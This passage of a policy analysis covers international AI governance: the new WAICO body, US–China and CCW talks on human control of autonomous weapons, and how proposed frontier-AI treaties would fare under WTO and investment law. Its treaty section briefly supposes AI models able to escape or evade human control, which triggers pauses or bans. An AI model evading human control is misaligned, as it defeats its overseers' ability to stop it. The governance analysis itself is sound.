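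Guey and colleagues see WAICO as a case of competitive regime creation, Julia Morse and Robert Keohane's (2014) term for dissatisfied states building a new institution to contest the rules of an existing one. Germany and its partners did something similar in 2009, when they founded the International Renewable Energy Agency because they thought the International Energy Agency neglected renewables. The two agencies later agreed to cooperate.

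The description fits WAICO's relationship with the Western-led groups. China is outside the G7, the OECD and the network of AI safety institutes, as are many developing countries. A UN advisory body found in 2024 that 118 countries belonged to none of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN. *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper 经济日报, cites this poor representation and the fragmentation of AI governance as reasons for WAICO. The complaint about representation is fair, but another organisation adds to the fragmentation unless others eventually close or merge with it.

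WAICO's relationship with the UN is harder to classify. Guterres attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative China had launched in 2023, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). WAICO's planned tasks include supporting the UN. It could do that by using the scientific panel's findings instead of commissioning its own, and by leaving technical standards to the organisations that already write them. If it duplicates the work of both, it will compete with them, even if its founders did not intend it to.

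### The case for one central body

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) used the history of trade, environmental and other regimes to assess whether a single organisation would work better. They found good arguments on both sides and concluded that a badly designed central body could be worse than fragmentation. As they expected, fragmentation has persisted.

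Their main argument for centralisation is that a central body has more political power. The WTO is so influential that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of breaking its rules. Separate bodies can work against each other for years. From 1987 the Montreal Protocol encouraged replacing ozone-destroying chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases. Governments took almost three decades to agree on a correction.

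Trade law later had a similar effect on AI when European officials changed the draft AI Act to suit the EU–UK trade agreement. No AI body has comparable influence over trade negotiators. This supports the argument about power, but it does not show that governments would give a central AI body as much power as the WTO has.

Cihon and colleagues also argued that one body would be cheaper and easier to join, since small countries and civil society groups struggle to follow many forums, and each forum has to hire its own experts. The number of bodies has grown since 2020, so the burden has almost certainly grown too. But several of the main initiatives were never open to the 118 countries missing from them, so this burden does not fully explain their absence.

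### The case against it

Central bodies are slow to create. Cihon and colleagues compare two rounds of trade talks. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on tariff cuts, while the 125 parties to the round that began in 1986 took 91 months to reach a deal. Cihon and colleagues expected small, informal groups to respond faster to new technology.

The evidence is mixed on whether central bodies take longer to set up than looser arrangements. The network of AI safety institutes, a looser arrangement, started work six months after leaders announced it. Canada and France proposed an international AI panel in 2018, and the UN appointed one only in 2026. Both cases suggest that central bodies are slower. But WAICO went from proposal to signature by 29 countries in under a year, partly because one government led the effort and asked little of the others. The Council of Europe convention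 has been slow to collect ratifications even though it doesn't create a central body, so some of the delay comes from using a treaty.

The argument that has held up best is that an agreement can attract many members or make strict demands, but seldom both. The UN Dialogue is open to every country and imposes no obligations. WAICO has 38 founding members and no announced safety duties, while the AI Act has fines but applies only in Europe. The New Delhi declaration also fits this pattern. But a small membership doesn't guarantee strict rules. The ten members of the safety institutes' network have made no binding commitments either.

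Cihon and colleagues warned that a central body could be brittle. They feared that powerful companies or states could capture it more easily than many separate bodies, and that its public failure would discredit later attempts. An ineffective body that survived might also block better ones. These warnings remain untested, and WAICO is not central enough to test them while the United States and the EU remain outside it.

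They were right that negotiations on a new technology are hard when a few states have far more at stake than the rest, and this obstacle is more immediate. The United States opposed the UN panel and has not joined WAICO. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all attempts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. A central body without the United States would have no authority over the country where most of the leading developers are based.

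## Human control of weapons in US–China understandings and UN talks

The United States rejects central international control of AI, but it discusses military AI with China. Both countries take part in UN talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. The main disagreement is about how much control people must keep over these weapons. The Council of Europe's AI convention doesn't settle this, because it excludes national defence.

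### What the two governments have announced

In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting, in nearly the same words. The agreement covers only the final decision, so it would allow an AI system to detect incoming missiles and recommend a response, even if the president had just six minutes to reject the recommendation.

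In September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). These arrangements help the two governments talk but don't restrict any weapon.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, and China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, was more specific on television the next day, saying that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). No written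 statement released after the talks contains this agreement.

Bessent also gave a narrower version, ruling out autonomy "for major military actions" in the same sentence and later speaking of not launching a "major military operation" without a human. An autonomous drone attack on one truck involves a military decision, but it is hardly a major operation.

Taken literally, the broad version would forbid weapons that both navies already have, such as ship-mounted guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles because a sailor would react too slowly. Neither government is likely to have given those up in a conversation, so the presidents probably meant something closer to the narrow version.

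### Whether an oral understanding can bind

An unwritten agreement can bind states, as Article 3 of the Vienna Convention recognises. The leading case is *Legal Status of Eastern Greenland* (1933), in which the Permanent Court of International Justice, the ICJ's predecessor, decided a dispute between Denmark and Norway.

In July 1919 Norway was asked to accept Denmark's claim to the whole of Greenland, and Denmark said it would not oppose Norwegian claims to Spitsbergen, an Arctic archipelago. Norway's foreign minister, Nils Claus Ihlen, told the Danish envoy that his government would not make any difficulties over Greenland. In 1931 Norway nevertheless declared part of eastern Greenland Norwegian. The Court held that Ihlen's reply bound Norway, which therefore could not contest Danish sovereignty or occupy any of the island.

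Denmark could prove the promise because Ihlen had made a note of what he said. In later cases the ICJ has required compelling evidence of unwritten agreements. In 2018 it rejected Bolivia's argument that decades of Chilean statements obliged Chile to negotiate over Bolivian access to the Pacific. The Court found that Chile had expressed willingness to negotiate but had not accepted a duty to do so.

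The table lists the facts that a lawyer would need.

| Fact needed | Greenland, 1919 | Shenzhen, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker could bind the state | Yes, a foreign minister on a foreign policy question | Yes, both presidents |
| The exact words | Recorded in Ihlen's own note | Unpublished; Bessent summarised them |
| A definite promise | Not to obstruct Denmark's claim | Unclear, because Bessent gave two versions |
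| A setting that suggests a legal commitment | A formal request, linked to Spitsbergen | Unknown |
| The other side's confirmation | Norway disputed the meaning, not the words | China confirmed only human control of AI in general |

On the facts known so far, the Shenzhen understanding is a non-binding commitment. The presidents clearly had the authority to bind their countries, but it is unclear whether each undertook to keep humans in specified decisions and meant this as a legal duty. If notes of the meeting showed that they did, the understanding could be binding. Bessent's interview doesn't make it binding, because he was describing what others had agreed rather than making a promise for the United States.

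American law requires the government to put binding oral agreements into writing and send them to Congress, so a text sent there would be strong evidence that the administration considers itself bound. Trump and Xi could also issue a joint statement at their meeting planned for mid-December in Miami. Even a binding promise would be hard to enforce, because neither country accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice.

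### The UN text on autonomous weapons

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties include the United States, China and Russia. They decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to draft "elements of an instrument" on autonomous weapons by 2026, without deciding whether the instrument would be binding.

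A November 2024 draft would have banned the use of lethal autonomous weapons without "context-appropriate" human control and judgement, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The December 2025 version of the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* still contained that phrase, along with a duty not to make or acquire autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully.

The United States objected to the phrase, arguing that it was new, that the law of armed conflict did not require it, and that states understood it differently, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. The United States wanted the group to explain existing rules in detail instead. The objection has some force, since two armies could follow very different practices and both call their control "context-appropriate", but the same is true of Bessent's word "involved".

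On 4 September 2026, the last day of the experts' talks, American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the text behind closed doors, according to a Washington Post investigation summarised in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). They removed requirements that the weapons operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" way, that users consider ethics, and that humans review targets identified by AI before an attack. Tan's *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026), drawing on the same investigation, reports that the two delegations had about ten lawyers each and that smaller delegations could not keep up with the changes.

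Austria's account supports this. At a preparatory meeting the following week, Austria complained that "a few delegations" had brought fundamental changes at the last minute, according to the United Nations transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The American delegate told the same meeting that the group had made "tremendous progress" on the human element.

The final text requires "control and human judgment" to ensure compliance with the law. The new word order matters because "human" no longer clearly describes "control". Greece preferred the original order but accepted the change because the text explains that humans exercise the control. Italy said they may do so indirectly, which could mean choosing a weapon's settings before launch.

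Türkiye interpreted the phrase even more loosely. According to a United Nations transcript of the final day, its delegate said the phrase sets no new legal standard and doesn't require constant human control. Türkiye also denied that the report requires anyone to share source code, a concern that also comes up in trade agreements.

American diplomats deleted a rule that humans should review the targets AI selects. This diluted a draft safety baseline, although no state had yet accepted the draft as law. It also makes Bessent's broad version harder to believe, because less than three months later he said that humans should be involved in any military decision.

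### The review conference and the General Assembly

The CCW parties met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November to decide what to do with the experts' text. A clear majority initially supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the parties weakened the proposal over the last night. The "protocol" became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding parts. At about two in the morning, the text called for parties to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia still refused, and by 3:30 the parties had replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate" and dropped the prohibitions.

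The expert group now has until the end of 2028 to develop an instrument by consensus. The parties will decide afterwards whether it is binding, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Switzerland, which presided, called this a significant step forward. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

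Switzerland has a point, because the experts previously had only to formulate "elements" and now have to produce an instrument. But the new mandate gives opponents two chances to stop a treaty, first when the group agrees on the content and then when the parties choose its legal form.

Support has been much stronger in the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough to adopt a resolution. The Assembly adopted resolutions on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4 in 2023, 166 to 3 in 2024 and 164 to 6 in 2025. The United States voted for the first two and against the 2025 resolution. None of these resolutions binds states or bans a weapon, but the Assembly could use the same majority to start treaty negotiations of its own.

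### The 2023 declaration and the military AI summits

The United States launched its non-binding Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023. More than fifty states have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. Under the declaration, endorsing states should use military AI within "a responsible human chain of command and control" and be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways.

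The first version also called for human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear weapons. The United States removed this sentence from the revised text it published that November. It was stricter than the Lima formula because "informing" a decision would cover the early-warning system that alerts a president to incoming missiles.

A separate series of summits on military AI began in The Hague in February 2023, where both the United States and China endorsed a general call to action. At the second, in Seoul in September 2024, 61 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed a "blueprint" that restored the broader wording on nuclear weapons. Two months later, Xi accepted the narrower wording in Lima. At the third summit, in the Spanish city of A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of 85 countries endorsed the final document, and neither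 the United States nor China did.

The bilateral talks therefore secured China's agreement to a specific statement on nuclear weapons, which the summits had not done, though this required a smaller commitment.

### One drone under six formulas

Suppose a commander sends a drone to destroy civilian lorries carrying ammunition for the enemy. The drone searches an area of 200 square kilometres for twelve hours, decides which lorries fit that description, and attacks them without human approval.

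According to the understanding the experts' chair read out on the last day, this drone meets their definition of an autonomous weapon because it picks its targets from a general class. If officers had identified one particular convoy themselves, it might fall outside the definition.

| Formula | Would it allow the drone? |
|---|---|
| Lima, 2024: human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Yes, because the drone isn't nuclear |
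| Shenzhen, 2026, as Bessent described it: a human "involved" | Probably, because the commander launched it |
| US-led declaration, 2023: a responsible human chain of command | Yes, if the commander is accountable |
| UN experts' final text: "control and human judgment" | Perhaps, if its settings keep every attack lawful |
| Clause deleted from the UN text: human review of targets identified by AI | No |
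| ICRC proposal: only targets that are military by nature | No |

In an August 2026 working paper for the experts' final session, the ICRC recommends limiting autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature" and banning those that target people directly (ICRC 2026). A tank is military by nature, but a civilian lorry becomes a lawful target only because of how someone uses it, which a drone may misjudge. These recommendations make the ICRC's general demand for "meaningful human control" somewhat more specific.

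The narrow version of Bessent's formula might even allow the army to let software launch the drone, since one drone is not a major operation.

### Existing law and weapons review

Even if the formula Trump and Xi agreed on allows the drone, its attacks must still comply with the law of armed conflict. Attackers must distinguish military targets from civilian ones, take precautions, and refrain from attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm. The commander may not use the drone where it can't tell a lorry full of ammunition from one full of flour.

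The special-law rule would not override these duties, because none of the formulas allows an attack that existing law forbids. Panama told the preparatory meeting that nobody could interpret the experts' elements as incompatible with existing obligations. Even a treaty could not permit attacks on civilians, because the basic rules of armed conflict are peremptory norms.

States also have duties before a war starts. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires parties to determine whether international law would prohibit using a new weapon in some or all circumstances. China is a party. The United States and Türkiye are not, though the US military reviews new weapons under its own policy.

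AI makes these reviews harder because a software update can change how an approved drone recognises lorries. France and the United States told the preparatory meeting that the experts still had to work out when a modified system needs another review. Until they do, a state could approve a drone once, update its software every month and still claim that it had complied.

In practice, the most important text for American commanders is a 2023 Pentagon directive requiring "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In June 2026, Trump ordered an update within 90 days, but the government had not published one by late September, according to Tan. A weaker directive would affect American weapons sooner than anything the experts in Geneva write by 2028.

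### Whether a bilateral formula would limit a UN treaty

The United States and China can't legally limit how strict other countries' commitments are, and if both later joined a stricter UN treaty, it would normally prevail over their own agreement.

The UN talks run by consensus, so American and Chinese diplomats can in practice block proposals. If they were content with a human being "involved", they could reject anything stricter by citing what their presidents had agreed. A 2022 Chinese working paper classed autonomous weapons as unacceptable only if they combined several features, including that nobody could stop them once started, so a weapon with an off switch would fall outside that category.

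Others counter that no treaty will restrain the most advanced weapons unless the countries building them agree, and that even loosely worded commitments are a start. South Korea, for example, told the preparatory meeting that the process could remain practical and effective only if all the major states took part.

The history of the Biological Weapons Convention supports both sides. Britain proposed a draft in 1969 that included UN investigations of alleged use. The talks made little progress until the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts in August 1971, and the convention opened for signature the following April. The treaty did not provide for inspections, and complaints went to the Security Council, where both powers could veto action. Their agreement made the treaty possible, but the treaty's weaknesses came from the text they wrote. The Soviet Union later ran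 a vast secret weapons programme.

A US–China formula alone would also not be enough. Russia blocked the last compromise in Geneva about a day after the Shenzhen meeting, and it can block another in 2028. Bessent's version is more likely to limit a future treaty than to produce one, unless Washington and Beijing write it down, define "involved" and persuade Moscow.

The majority could instead negotiate outside the CCW, as Løvold recommends. Governments did this after the CCW adopted weak rules on landmines in 1996, and the next year they signed a complete ban without the United States, China or Russia. India and South Africa oppose splitting the talks on autonomous weapons.

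If a strict treaty emerged outside the CCW and a permissive CCW protocol followed in 2028, states that had joined both could argue that the protocol released them from the treaty's ban in their relations with each other. A clause in the strict treaty giving its ban priority over later agreements could prevent that argument, unless the protocol gave itself priority.

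## A future treaty limiting frontier AI, and existing trade and investment law

No treaty in force limits how powerful an AI model may become, but researchers have published designs for one. Such a treaty would operate alongside older agreements that protect trade and foreign investment. If it required governments to withhold chips from a country or to stop a company's training run, the country or the company could try to challenge those measures under the older agreements.

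### Two proposed treaties

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals published since 2023 and recommended a "conditional" treaty. Developers would have to undergo audits to train models using more than a certain amount of computation. Public AI safety institutes would set that amount and test the models during development, with access to their inner workings. If an institute found an unacceptable risk, governments would have to make sure the developer paused. In an earlier version, Existential Risk Observatory's *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, signatories would halt unsafe training once AI came too close to escaping human control.

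The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation, expects catastrophe if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, and it doesn't want to wait for a test to reveal the danger. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen articles drafted for MIRI. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents them as one example of such an agreement.

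The draft would ban any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> computing operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took about three times the limit. American and Chinese inspectors would each have to approve any run between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Members would also move every sizeable group of AI chips into monitored facilities. The cut-off is the computing power of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

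| | Conditional treaty | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Training above a threshold that safety institutes set | Training above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, whatever tests show |
| Limit on training | Audits, then a pause if the risk is unacceptable | A ban, with approval needed from 10<sup>22</sup> operations |
| Limit on chips | None, but sellers and cloud companies report | Monitored facilities; possible caps on production |
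| Inspection | Routine or at short notice, perhaps by an international body | Continuous at declared sites; within 24 hours at suspected ones |
| Non-parties | No provision | Normally no chips; sanctions and, as a last resort, force |
| Trade and investment treaties | No provision | No provision |

Scholefield and colleagues regard trade and sharing AI's benefits as the two most promising incentives for joining, so a final version of their treaty might include trade restrictions. The MIRI draft already includes them, and without a conflict clause, the ordinary rules on successive treaties would apply to them.

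### A chip ban against a country that stays out

Suppose the United States, China, South Korea and forty other countries join the MIRI agreement, and India does not. A South Korean company wants to sell 50,000 AI chips to a data centre in Mumbai, and the South Korean government refuses permission. South Korea and India both belong to the World Trade Organization.

Article XI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's main treaty on goods, forbids WTO members to ban or restrict exports to one another except through duties, taxes or other charges. A licensing system that normally refuses licences is such a restriction. Article I requires any advantage given to exports for one country to be given to exports of the same product for every WTO member. The MIRI draft treaty presumes approval for chip sales to its own members and denial for sales to everyone else, so India could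 complain under both articles if it did not join.

India never consented to the MIRI agreement, so the agreement cannot reduce India's WTO rights. South Korea would have a duty to its treaty partners to apply the ban and a duty to India to keep trade open. Unless a GATT exception applies, these duties conflict even in the narrow sense.

The closest real dispute concerns American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. China filed a WTO complaint in December 2022, arguing that the United States was protecting its technological lead in the name of security. Jaffe (2026), in *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, calls the legality of the controls "a surprisingly close call" and points out that no GATT or WTO body has held that export controls of this kind break the main trade rules. When Jaffe wrote, the complaint had not reached a panel, the group of experts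 that hears a WTO case.

### Chips and the protection of human life

Article XX of the GATT allows measures "necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health". A ban intended to prevent human extinction clearly has that aim. India could not defeat this defence by arguing that many scientists consider the danger remote. When the WTO's Appellate Body upheld a French ban on asbestos in 2001, it held that a government may rely in good faith on a respected minority view among scientists.

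South Korea would have more trouble showing that the ban was necessary. India could offer to put the chips in a data centre open to the same inspectors who check data centres in member countries. If South Korea still refused, it would have to explain why these inspections were sufficient in South Korea but not in India.

Article XX also forbids arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination between countries. In 2007 the Appellate Body accepted that Brazil could ban imports of retreaded tyres to protect health, since discarded tyres collect water in which mosquitoes breed. But Brazil had exempted its partners in the Mercosur trade bloc after a Mercosur tribunal ruled against the ban, and the Appellate Body faulted the exemption because it had nothing to do with health. South Korea therefore could not justify treating India differently merely by citing its duties under an AI treaty. It would have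 to connect the difference to safety, which it could do if inspectors monitored the chips in member countries but not in India.

The members of an AI treaty should make India a serious offer before they cut off its chips. A dispute over sea turtles suggests that this would strengthen their defence. The United States banned shrimp from countries whose fishing boats lacked devices to let turtles escape. It lost the case in 1998, partly because it had negotiated seriously with some exporting countries and not with others. It won in 2001, after it had tried in good faith to negotiate with all of them and had begun to accept other methods that protected turtles equally well.

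Panels do reject weak claims under Article XX. *Talk the Talk and Walk the Walk* (Zhou, 2026) reports that in January 2026 a panel ruled against American tax credits in a case brought by China and did not accept that public morals justified them.

### What counts as a security emergency

The GATT's security exception, Article XXI(b), is more generous in one respect, because it lets a member take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests". But the action must relate to nuclear materials or to arms and military supplies, or be "taken in time of war or other emergency in international relations". AI chips are not nuclear materials. Chips for the Indian army would count as military supplies, but chips for a commercial data centre probably would not, unless the centre also served the army. South Korea would therefore normally have to rely on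 the ground of war or other emergency.

Russia relied on the same clause after it restricted Ukrainian goods travelling through its territory to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. It argued that it alone could judge whether the exception applied. The WTO panel in *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* (2019) disagreed. It reasoned that the listed situations are meant to limit a member's discretion, and that they could not do so if the member itself decided whether they existed.

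Whether there is an emergency is therefore a question of fact for the panel. The panel said the term generally covers armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, and general instability in or around a state. Political or economic disputes alone are not enough. Once an emergency exists, the test is much easier to meet. The member must identify its security interests in good faith, and its measures must be a plausible way of protecting them. Russia won because its relations with Ukraine had been in crisis since 2014.

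On 9 December 2022, WTO panels ruled for China, Norway, Switzerland and Türkiye against American tariffs on steel and aluminium. In China's case, the panel found no war or emergency that could justify the tariffs (WTO, 2022). Alexander (2023), in *The 2022 U.S. Steel/Aluminum Tariff Ruling*, concludes that the four rulings quashed the idea of unlimited discretion. Another case concerned an American requirement that importers label goods from Hong Kong as Chinese. The panel found that the United States had not shown the situation in Hong Kong to be an emergency (see the journal note *United States–Origin Marking Requirement*).

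Under these rulings, a country defending a routine refusal to sell chips to a friendly country would probably lose. South Korea would have a good case for refusing to sell to India if India were secretly assembling a forbidden cluster and other governments were threatening to destroy it. But the MIRI draft is meant to keep chips out of such a place long before then. The members could argue that a race to superintelligence is an emergency in itself. A non-binding General Assembly resolution saying so would help, since the panel in Russia's case used Assembly resolutions as evidence of the crisis.

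The American government rejects this line of rulings. USTR maintains that WTO members never agreed to legal review of their security measures. The United States appealed the 2022 rulings to the Appellate Body, which has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019 because Washington blocks the appointment of its members. An appeal therefore leaves a ruling without binding force. The WTO's *Panel to review Indian measures on batteries, e-vehicles* reports that the United States also appealed the 2026 tax credit ruling, despite China's protests.

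Washington also wants the security exception to be fully "self-judging", meaning that each member alone would decide whether its measures qualify. That would protect the chip ban, but also any government that used AI safety as an excuse to shut out a competitor. South Centre's *The IRA Panel Ruling and the Crisis of WTO Reform* (2026) objects that only countries powerful enough to invoke security would benefit in practice.

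### The Montreal Protocol's trade bans

Governments have used a treaty to restrict trade with non-parties before. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required its parties to stop importing ozone-destroying chemicals from non-parties, and later to stop exporting the chemicals to them. During the negotiations, a lawyer from the GATT secretariat advised that Article XX could probably justify the bans. No country challenged them, and every UN member eventually joined the protocol, which left no non-party among them to bring a challenge.

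As with chips, a few countries made most of the chemicals, so a country that stayed out of the protocol risked losing supplies and customers. The protocol was also fair to non-parties that complied with its limits, letting them keep trading if they supplied data to prove their compliance and the members confirmed it.

The MIRI draft has no general exemption of this kind. Under its first article, only members may operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. Taiwan produces most of the world's AI chips but has an uncertain diplomatic status. The commentary suggests that it could declare itself bound by the agreement's principles and admit inspectors, much as it already does with its nuclear facilities. Offering the same terms to India would greatly strengthen the members' case under Article XX.

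The comparison is also weaker because ozone-destroying chemicals do damage wherever they escape, while a chip is harmless until somebody uses it for a forbidden purpose. India could therefore argue that the members should control how chips are used instead of restricting trade in them.

The treaty's members could also ask the WTO for a waiver. In 2003 the WTO waived Article XI and the equal treatment rules for governments that refused to trade rough diamonds with countries outside the Kimberley Process, a scheme to stop rebel armies from financing themselves with diamonds. A waiver would remove the legal doubt. Formally, three-quarters of the WTO's members must approve it, but they normally decide by consensus, so India could probably block it.

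### Halting a foreign company's training run

Unlike WTO rules, investment treaties let a private company from one member country take the government of another to arbitration and claim damages. These treaties usually forbid governments from expropriating a foreign investment without compensation, treating it unfairly or discriminating against it.

Suppose Britain has joined the conditional treaty, and an Emirati company has spent £2 billion training a model in Wales. Britain's safety institute finds that the model can evade human control, and the government orders a pause. The company claims compensation for its losses under a British-Emirati investment treaty with the usual clauses.

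Britain would have a good defence. Arbitrators generally accept that a genuine, even-handed measure to protect the public is not an expropriation, even if it is expensive for the investor. For this reason, a tribunal in 2016 rejected Philip Morris's claim against Uruguay over strict rules on cigarette packets. The institute's evidence and the safety treaty would help show that Britain acted in good faith. The company's case would be stronger if a minister had promised in writing that it could finish the run, or if Britain had let a domestic rival continue with an equally dangerous model.

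Scher and colleagues suggest that the American government could bring chips into monitored facilities by using its constitutional power to seize property for public purposes, provided it pays the owners. Foreign owners could also demand compensation under an investment treaty.

Even if the Emirati company won, the two treaties would not conflict in the narrow sense, because Britain could still stop the training run and compensate the company. The investment treaty would make it more expensive for Britain to comply with the safety treaty, but would not forbid it from doing so.

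Claims under the Energy Charter Treaty, a 1994 agreement that protects energy investments, suggest how much a state might have to pay investors if it limited frontier AI. The treaty would not cover a training run, though it might cover a power station built to supply one. After Germany decided to close its nuclear plants following the 2011 Fukushima disaster, the Swedish state company Vattenfall claimed about €4.7 billion under the treaty. In 2021 Germany agreed to pay four power companies about €2.4 billion, of which Vattenfall received about €1.4 billion. The treaty claim was only part of the reason for the settlement, because Germany's constitutional court had also ordered compensation.

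A state can still face claims from investors for years after it leaves an investment treaty. Italy's withdrawal from the Energy Charter Treaty took effect in 2016, but the treaty protects investments made before then for another twenty years. In 2022 a tribunal ordered Italy to pay the British company Rockhopper €190 million after a ban on oil drilling near the coast stopped its project. An annulment committee cancelled the award in 2025.

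### When only some members change the treaty

The parties to an AI treaty could agree among themselves that investors may not claim compensation for halted training runs. EU countries tried something similar with the Energy Charter Treaty, and it has not worked very well.

The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2021 that an investor from one EU country could not use the Energy Charter Treaty's arbitration clause against another EU country. On 26 June 2024 the EU and every member state except Hungary declared that the clause had never applied between them. They also settled the text of a side agreement that confirms this and extends it to the treaty's protection of existing investments for twenty years after a country withdraws.

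Arbitrators have generally kept hearing such claims. Their authority comes from the Energy Charter Treaty, not EU law, and they usually assess their jurisdiction as of the day the investor filed the claim. Under Article 16, the treaty's unusual conflict clause, another agreement between some members on the same subject may not take away a right that is more favourable to the investor. The tribunal in Vattenfall's nuclear case relied on this clause in 2018 when it refused to dismiss the claim. One tribunal decided differently in 2022, in a case against Spain, but its legal seat was in Stockholm, so it took EU law into account.

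National courts have divided along similar lines. In August 2024, two months after the declaration, a US appeals court held that US courts had jurisdiction over investors' suits to enforce awards against Spain. In March 2025, the European Commission ruled that paying one of those awards, worth €101 million, would be illegal state aid, so a US court may order Spain to make a payment that EU law forbids.

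Members of an AI treaty would not have a common supreme court to back them, as EU countries did. If Britain and the Emirates wanted to exclude claims over halted training runs, they would do best to amend their investment treaty before any dispute arose and cancel the continuing protection of older investments at the same time. Even then, if the Emirati company had invested through a subsidiary in a country outside the AI treaty, the subsidiary could claim under that country's investment treaty with Britain, which the amendment would not change.

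### What the Security Council could add

A binding resolution of the UN Security Council would solve most of the problem with India, because Article 103 of the UN Charter would make it prevail over trade and investment treaties. The GATT has a matching exception, Article XXI(c), for action under the Charter to maintain peace. South Korea could then refuse to sell the chips without proving an emergency.

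The Council has made general rules like this before. Resolution 1540 of 2004 required every state to control exports of materials for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, including states that had not joined any of the treaties on those weapons. A similar resolution on AI chips could require India to register its clusters and admit inspectors.

A UN Security Council resolution would not automatically cancel the Emirati company's claim against Britain, since Britain could obey the Council and still pay compensation. The Council would have to expressly bar such claims. It did so in 1991, when it told states to make sure that Iraq and Iraqi companies could not claim over contracts disrupted by UN sanctions.

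The permanent members' vetoes make such a resolution unlikely. The United States, which rejects central international control of AI, would almost certainly veto one today. Even if the United States and China had already agreed on a treaty, Russia could still refuse, as it did in the recent talks on autonomous weapons. A permanent member might also fear that the Council's rules would one day apply to its own data centres or those of an ally.

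Without a resolution or its own consent, India would have no duty to stop a training run, register its chips or let anyone inspect them. The members could control only what they sold to India and what they did themselves.

Article XII of the MIRI draft lets members sabotage a country's computers or, as a last resort, attack its data centres if that country seems about to develop superintelligence, whether or not it has joined the agreement. The draft bases this on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. But Article 51 covers self-defence against an armed attack, and a training run is not one. Some governments accept self-defence against an imminent attack, but far fewer would accept it against a model that might become dangerous.

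Members also promise not to treat such an operation as aggression. India would have made no such promise, and the UN Charter's ban on force would prevail over the agreement even for members. The agreement therefore could not make an unlawful air strike on Mumbai lawful.

### Whether the exceptions leave enough room

There is a serious case that existing law would obstruct a frontier AI treaty. Governments may be unable to use the security exception until the danger has become a crisis, and to use the general exception they must show that no milder measure would work. Investors can claim for money they have already lost. Officials may also weaken a treaty before anyone complains, as European trade officials weakened the draft AI Act.

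The argument that existing law leaves enough room for a treaty is stronger for chips. Article XX has allowed bans on asbestos and on shrimp caught without protection for turtles, and a treaty that offered India inspections on equal terms would fit it quite well. The WTO's remedies are also mild. A country that wins a case must normally wait for the other side to change its rules. It can retaliate if the other side doesn't, but it gets no damages for trade it has already lost. The American chip controls have operated for four years despite China's complaint. A WTO panel would pose little risk to a coalition that included both the United States and China.

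Relying on the WTO's weakness would be unwise, though, because India would need a working court if South Korea used the AI treaty to keep chips from an Indian competitor that posed no danger.

Investment claims are a bigger obstacle, especially for a smaller country. An award of a billion pounds would be painful for Britain, but the threat of one might deter a poorer government from ordering a pause. The conditional treaty is more exposed to such claims than the MIRI draft's ban on large training runs, because it lets companies start training and stops them only after they have spent the money.

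## Treaty clauses that protect an earlier safety standard

Neither the conditional treaty nor the MIRI draft has a clause on how it relates to trade and investment treaties. Their drafters could add one, and older treaties offer plenty of wording to copy. The clause would have to deal with more than open contradictions, because a later text can dilute an earlier safety baseline in several ways:

- **Omission:** governments leave an earlier promise out of the next text, as they did with risk thresholds after the Seoul summit.
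- **Side agreement:** some parties release one another from a duty under a treaty they share with others.
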